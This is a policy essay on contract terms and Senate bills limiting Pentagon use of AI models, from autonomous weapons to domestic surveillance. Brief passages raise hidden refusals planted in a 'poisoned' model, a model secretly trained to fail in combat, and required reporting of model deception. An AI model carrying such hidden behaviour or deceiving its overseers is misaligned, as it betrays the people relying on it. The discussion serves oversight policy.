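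The simplest improvement is to write the forbidden uses into the contract. Anthropic's older commercial terms let the company change its customers' obligations by editing its usage policy, and military planners don't want to build a targeting system on rules that the supplier might tighten later. A closed list removes that risk, but the department then needs the supplier's consent to lift any of the limits, even if a new Secretary disagrees with them.

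The list also has to define its terms. OpenAI's contract bars only intentional domestic surveillance, and Tillipman warns that this limit may leave the ban with little effect. She proposes either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products of other work or adding controls for handling them. If a search for a foreign smuggling network produced profiles of 300 Americans, for instance, the controls could require the department to log the profiles and restrict access to them. Either approach would slow ordinary intelligence work.

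Limits that depend on department policy, like OpenAI's on autonomous weapons, became less secure on 5 June. That day, Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, among other things, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A clause could instead fix the directive's text of 25 January 2023 as a minimum for the life of the agreement. This would add complexity for the department, since eight suppliers who signed on eight dates could leave officers with several versions of the same rule. The department could avoid most of that by using one reference date for every supplier.

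The department also needs to know that a supplier won't add restrictions partway through a contract. The contract could require 60 days' notice of any policy change that affects the department, and written consent to any change that narrows what the department may do. This would be hard to reconcile with Pete Hegseth's wish to receive each new model within 30 days of its public release. If the supplier decides on a new refusal late in training, the department would have to accept the model with the refusal, wait, or stay on the old version. The clause would also need to distinguish warnings from new prohibitions, so that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could warn the model's users at once, without waiting for consent.

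Refusals that a developer trains into a model need their own contract term. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if OpenAI's filters block something that "any lawful use" permits, and the company's published terms do not resolve this. The General Services Administration's March draft for civilian agencies would have settled it in the government's favour by barring a system from refusing on the basis of the contractor's discretionary policies. A less drastic option is for the supplier to list, before delivery, each kind of request it has trained the model to refuse, and for the department to test the model against that list. Listed refusals would count as part of the product, and any other refusal the supplier had deliberately trained would count as a defect.

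This would partly address the government's fear of a "poisoned" model, although testers could still miss a hidden refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Disclosure takes staff and time on the buyer's side, and it creates a document that would be useful to an enemy because it records what the model will not do in a war. Still, the department already tests each new Claude model before approving it. Tillipman thinks the more serious failure in AI purchasing is that the government cannot obtain enough transparency and audit rights, and disclosure of refusals would give it some of both.

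Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, objected most strongly to having to call Anthropic "in real time" for an exception. A contract could instead let the department grant the exception itself and tell the supplier afterwards. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a similar arrangement between the department and Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would normally require 15 days' notice to the armed services committees before the first operational use of a sensitive type of AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could give the notice up to 48 hours after that use began, with an explanation. A similar contract term would require little of the department beyond a written record. The supplier would give up more, because it could no longer prevent the use.

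The parties could also agree that the department's only response to a disagreement about permitted uses would be termination for convenience, and that the supplier would keep the model running for, say, 180 days while the department moves to another. The department would pay for two systems during the overlap and give up the threat of harsher measures. But a commander would no longer need to fear that a supplier might withdraw in the middle of a campaign. Tillipman cites a report in *The Washington Post* that officers depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. A supplier's promise to keep the model running during the transition would make such powers less necessary.

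### One clause in a night operation

A short clause combining several of these terms might read:

> 1. The Department may use the Model for any lawful purpose, except to select and attack people without human approval of each attack.
> 2. If lives are in immediate danger, the commander on duty may suspend this limit for up to 12 hours. The Department will inform the Supplier within the following 48 hours.
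> 3. Annex A lists every kind of request that the Supplier has trained the Model to refuse. The Supplier will not deliver a version with further refusals unless the Department agrees in writing.
> 4. If the parties disagree about a permitted use, either may end this contract. The Supplier will then keep the Model running for 180 days on the existing terms.

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m., radar at an American air base abroad detects 40 drones four minutes away, and the defence system uses the model to match interceptors to them. So far the clause works, because paragraph 1 lets the staff use the model against drones, which are not people, without asking permission, and they know from Annex A and their own tests that the model will do it.

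Ten minutes later, sensors find the crews who launched the drones, moving between six trucks and preparing another attack. The commander wants the model to identify the crews and send armed drones after them without an officer approving each strike. Paragraph 1 forbids that, but paragraph 2 lets her suspend the limit on her own authority. She notes the time and gives the order without calling the supplier, which on paper fully meets Michael's objection.

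But if Annex A includes a refusal to choose human targets, the model will still refuse at 2:21, because the commander's order changes what she is permitted to do, not how the model was trained. The supplier could avoid this by also delivering a version without the refusal, or a switch that turns it off, but the limit would then depend entirely on the department's good faith, as Anthropic's contractual bans did. The clause therefore can't provide both a reliable refusal for the supplier and a reliable exception for the commander.

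The exception also permits the use for which Anthropic thought its model too unreliable, and does so when tired operators are least likely to notice that one of the trucks belongs to a baker. Paragraph 2 specifies who may take the risk but not how large it is. The department could find that out only by testing the model on scenes like this one beforehand.

The limit would also be hard to enforce. If the commander suspends it every night for a month, the supplier receives about 30 notices and can respond only by ending the contract, after which it must keep the model running for six more months. A cap on suspensions would help, but it would also need to be enforced. Tillipman explains that under ordinary procurement law a contractor normally has to keep performing during a dispute and seek relief later, usually in money. Agreements outside the acquisition regulation, like Anthropic's of July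 2025, lack even that procedure unless the parties write one in. A developer whose model reaches the base through another company's platform might never receive the notices, because the department would owe them to the company that signed the contract.

### Why a good clause may not protect the supplier

All of this assumes that the department keeps to the contract or ends it in the agreed way. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the department could instead exclude the developer, because training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the developer's motives. The department's signature on the contract doesn't change that definition. Annex A might even make exclusion easier to justify, since it would be a signed list of the ways the developer controls what the model does.

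The contract would still have some value as evidence. A Secretary who had agreed to a refusal in March and tested it in April would struggle to explain in May why the same refusal made immediate exclusion necessary for national security. But the court reviewed Hegseth's reasons leniently and let him choose an immediate break over a slower review, so a later Secretary could reasonably expect the same treatment.

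The parties could go further and write that the department will never use Section 4713 over a disclosed refusal, but they probably could not rely on that promise with much confidence. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court discussed its long-standing rule that a government contract surrenders sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Even unmistakable terms might fail, because an official who signs a purchase agreement may have no authority to give away a power that Congress gave to the head of the agency. The head of another agency, who did not sign the agreement, could still use the same power over that agency's purchases.

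Suing for breach would not help much either. The supplier could claim its losses under that contract. In Anthropic's case, those losses would have been a small fraction of the revenue the government's combined measures threatened. A developer deciding whether to insist on a limit will consider the larger loss, which a contract with the department does little to reduce.

### Bills that would limit the use itself

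The appeal of several bills that Democratic senators introduced between March and June 2026 is that if Congress forbids a use, an "any lawful use" term no longer covers it. If Congress banned profiling a whole town, for example, a supplier could accept the department's clause without exceptions and still know that nobody may legally use its model for that purpose.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the shortest of the proposals on 17 March. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the department from using AI to monitor or profile people inside the country, even with purchased data, unless it has an "individualized, articulable legal basis". For example, a unit that bought the phone records of everyone living near a naval base would need a legal basis for each person it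 used a model to profile.

Slotkin's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's ban. It forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which largely repeats the directive's phrase and could allow a drone swarm that senior officials had approved. For other uses of AI in these weapons, the bill requires consistency with the directive as it stood in January 2023. That would put the old text into law, so the rewrite that Trump ordered would not change the requirement.

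The Secretary could waive the weapons limit for a system for up to a year at a time, but only after certifying that the system produces results contrary to the commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Anthropic and the department disagreed on a similar engineering question. If experienced operators misidentify 2 vehicles in 100 at night, for example, a tester would need about 150 trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the machine is no worse. The tester would have to repeat the trials for very different conditions, such as fog or a crowded city. Slotkin's proposal allows no waiver for nuclear weapons or surveillance.

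Gillibrand's June bill is stricter. According to *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), it would generally prohibit deploying autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions such as cybersecurity, missile interception and non-lethal force. It would also ban using AI for domestic surveillance, choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons. For anything outside the exceptions, the Secretary would have to ask Congress to approve each system by joint resolution, and the approval would last three years. This would give elected officials the decision that the administration says no company should make. The approval process would not help on the night of the drone attack, however, unless Congress had already approved the system. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined the bill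 when she announced it.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026) relies mainly on command responsibility. For each engagement or class of engagements, a named commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", however much of the targeting an AI system had done. A drone that lost contact with its operators could not attack targets that no authorized person had selected. OpenAI's reliance on cloud deployment doesn't cover that case if the department puts another model on the drone. The bill would also exempt some defences against incoming fire when there is too little time to approve each shot and nobody is likely to die or be seriously injured.

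The HALO Act covers surveillance in more detail than Slotkin's bill. It would forbid the department to use AI to track anyone's location in the United States, including with data from brokers, without an individual court order or other specific legal authority. But another section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from these prohibitions, and an AI agent that profiles people on its own might fit that description. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to exempt the surveillance tools the bill bans, but the department's lawyers would be entitled to rely on the wording.

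Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed more independent testing. His bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision before the department fields it. The director's reviewers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon. The department would also keep a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety. Many of the design requirements apply only as far as "practicable" or when "appropriate given system design", so a weapon whose design leaves no time for a person to intervene might comply. The bill does not specifically address domestic surveillance.

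| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance in the United States | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Human judgment and supervision for lethal force; the Secretary can waive this for a year | Banned without a legal basis for each person | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand | General ban with exceptions; Congress can approve others for three years | Banned | No AI in use or target selection |
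| Schiff | A named commander keeps control; senior review for most systems | Detailed bans, but with a doubtful exemption | A person must stay in the chain of decision |
| Kelly | Certification by the test director for systems without human supervision | No specific limit | No specific limit |

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

Few bills of this kind pass on their own. Their most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on military AI in its version by a vote of 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Liang traces most of the rules' wording to the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to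 Kelly's bill.

The committee's text would turn the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", ways for operators to intervene, and records of how a system selected its targets. It also prohibits AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, doesn't cover nuclear targeting. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It would therefore give Anthropic some legal support for its concern about weapons, but less for its concern about surveillance.

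Putting the review into a statute would still matter, because a use that broke the statute would plainly be unlawful, and Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" could not waive the requirement.

The choice of reviewer also matters. The Coons and Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering verify a system's design before development. Michael holds that post, and the California court faulted the department for letting him assess the risk Anthropic posed while he negotiated with the company. The committee would have the test director judge whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

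The House version is less detailed. Liang reports that it would require the Pentagon to update its directive after considering many of the same issues, which leaves most of the decisions to the department. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for approving new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

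A less noticed part of the House bill could weaken the limits suppliers set on military use. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a section that would automatically apply "government purpose rights" to all software under a contract, subcontract or other agreement "unless otherwise proven". Such rights normally let the government use and modify software for any government purpose. Applied to an AI model, they could give the department much of what an "any lawful use" term does, without negotiation. A developer could presumably try to prove that it built the model with its own money. The Senate version covers only noncommercial products and services. That should exclude a model on sale to the public, but perhaps not one the developer has retrained for the armed forces.

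The House passed its defense policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had failed a week earlier to begin debate on its own bill, by 50 votes to 46, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending. Staff from both chambers began reconciling the texts in September anyway. In *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 17 November 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expected the four committee leaders to meet for the first time the following week and thought a floor vote unlikely before December. The firm still considered enactment likely, although the senior Democrat on the House committee was not sure that Trump would sign a compromise.

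Spending and Iran, much more than AI, are holding up the bill. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December. Public reports don't make clear whether the negotiators had agreed on a final text by early December, or which of the AI provisions they would keep. Slotkin saw the inclusion of those provisions in the Senate committee's starting draft as a sign of agreement between the parties, and said nothing controversial would have got in, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

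### Limiting the power to exclude

A law against a particular use would have prevented much of the dispute between Anthropic and the department, but a supplier could still face exclusion over the next disagreement. The bills by Slotkin, Schiff and Kelly contain no protection against such exclusion, and Gillibrand's office lists none in its summary of her bill. Castro objected to using exclusion as bargaining leverage, and Congress could write that objection into law in several ways.

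Congress could narrow the definition of supply chain risk. Copying the word "adversary" from Section 3252 into Section 4713 would have protected Anthropic, since even the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive. But that change would also exclude some real risks. An American engineer who secretly trained a model to fail in combat out of idealism might not be an adversary, yet the department would have good reason to remove the model. A better test would be whether the supplier concealed the restriction. If Congress limited "otherwise manipulate" to functions that the supplier had not disclosed, the engineer's model would still count as a risk, but Anthropic's published bans would not, nor would a photocopier openly designed not to copy banknotes.

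Stronger notice rules would help less. Congress could bar an agency from using Section 4713's urgent procedure if it plans to keep using the product for more than, say, 30 days. Under that rule, Hegseth would have had to hear from Anthropic before deciding, because he allowed up to six months of continued use. He might well have made the same decision, since he later refused to reconsider it. But the company's explanation that it could not access a deployed model would have been in the record from the beginning, and he would have had to consider it. The rule would need an exception for suppliers who might use the notice to hide evidence or do damage.

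The most direct protection would be a rule that refusing a contract term is not a ground for exclusion. This would have decided Anthropic's case even on the majority's view of the facts, because the majority found that the department excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. The rule can't cover every term, because a supplier that refuses to let the government inspect its product for malicious code, or to say who owns it, gives good reason for suspicion. Congress could limit the protection to terms about what the buyer may do with the product. An agency determined to punish a supplier would then look for another reason, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it, as both courts did over Anthropic's speech. But the agency would need evidence of something besides a failed negotiation.

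### The objections

The government's main objection is that these proposals give private companies a say in military operations. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, asks whether companies can set binding limits on their technology or whether those limits must yield to national security. The objection is strong against a supplier who decides case by case, but much weaker against a limit that the department accepted in advance and can suspend by itself. It does not apply to limits set by statute, because Congress writes those. According to a comment published by the University of Oxford, firms have tried to set limits through usage policies because there are no clear institutional frameworks. If that is right, the surest way to reduce the companies' influence is to pass clear rules.

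A protected supplier might also exploit its position. If its model were far better than any other, and the law barred the government from retaliating, the company could demand new limits at each renewal. Eight companies now supply the classified networks, so competition would partly reduce this risk. The handover period would also help, because the supplier could not threaten to withdraw suddenly during it. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to order more of the same service on the supplier's existing terms. None of these measures gives the department a better model than the one it is leaving, and even 180 days may be too short to replace a critical system. A department that wants to avoid this dependence has to pay to keep a second supplier ready while relations with the first are still good.

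Michael thinks fixed limits become outdated. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, he said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies should change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Joni Ernst, also doubted that the directive suited the present pace, with the Pentagon asking to raise funding for one autonomous weapons programme from $225 million to $55 billion in a year.

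He is right that nobody could approve each shot in 90 seconds, but the bills largely allow for this. Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills both make exceptions for missile defence, and Kelly's does not prohibit interceptors that people supervise. Slotkin's waiver and Gillibrand's approvals expire, so officials would have to look at the evidence again. Congress could also correct an outdated limit in its annual defence policy bill. A date fixed in a contract is harder to correct because the supplier has to agree, which is a reason to keep such contracts short and put long-term limits in statutes. But if the limits change as often as the department would like, a developer can't rely on them when it decides whether to sell.

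The hardest objection is that limits on use would not make the department trust its suppliers. Congress can forbid the department to use AI for domestic surveillance, but that won't reassure an officer who suspects that a supplier has hidden a refusal in its next model. Gillibrand's bill would help a little by requiring contractors to report tampering with training data or safety filters within 72 hours, and seriously concerning behaviour that they had not already disclosed, such as deception by a model, within seven days. But a supplier acting in bad faith would not report, so the department would still have to rely on its own tests. If it distrusted the company even after those, it could buy from someone else, and none of the proposals would prevent that.
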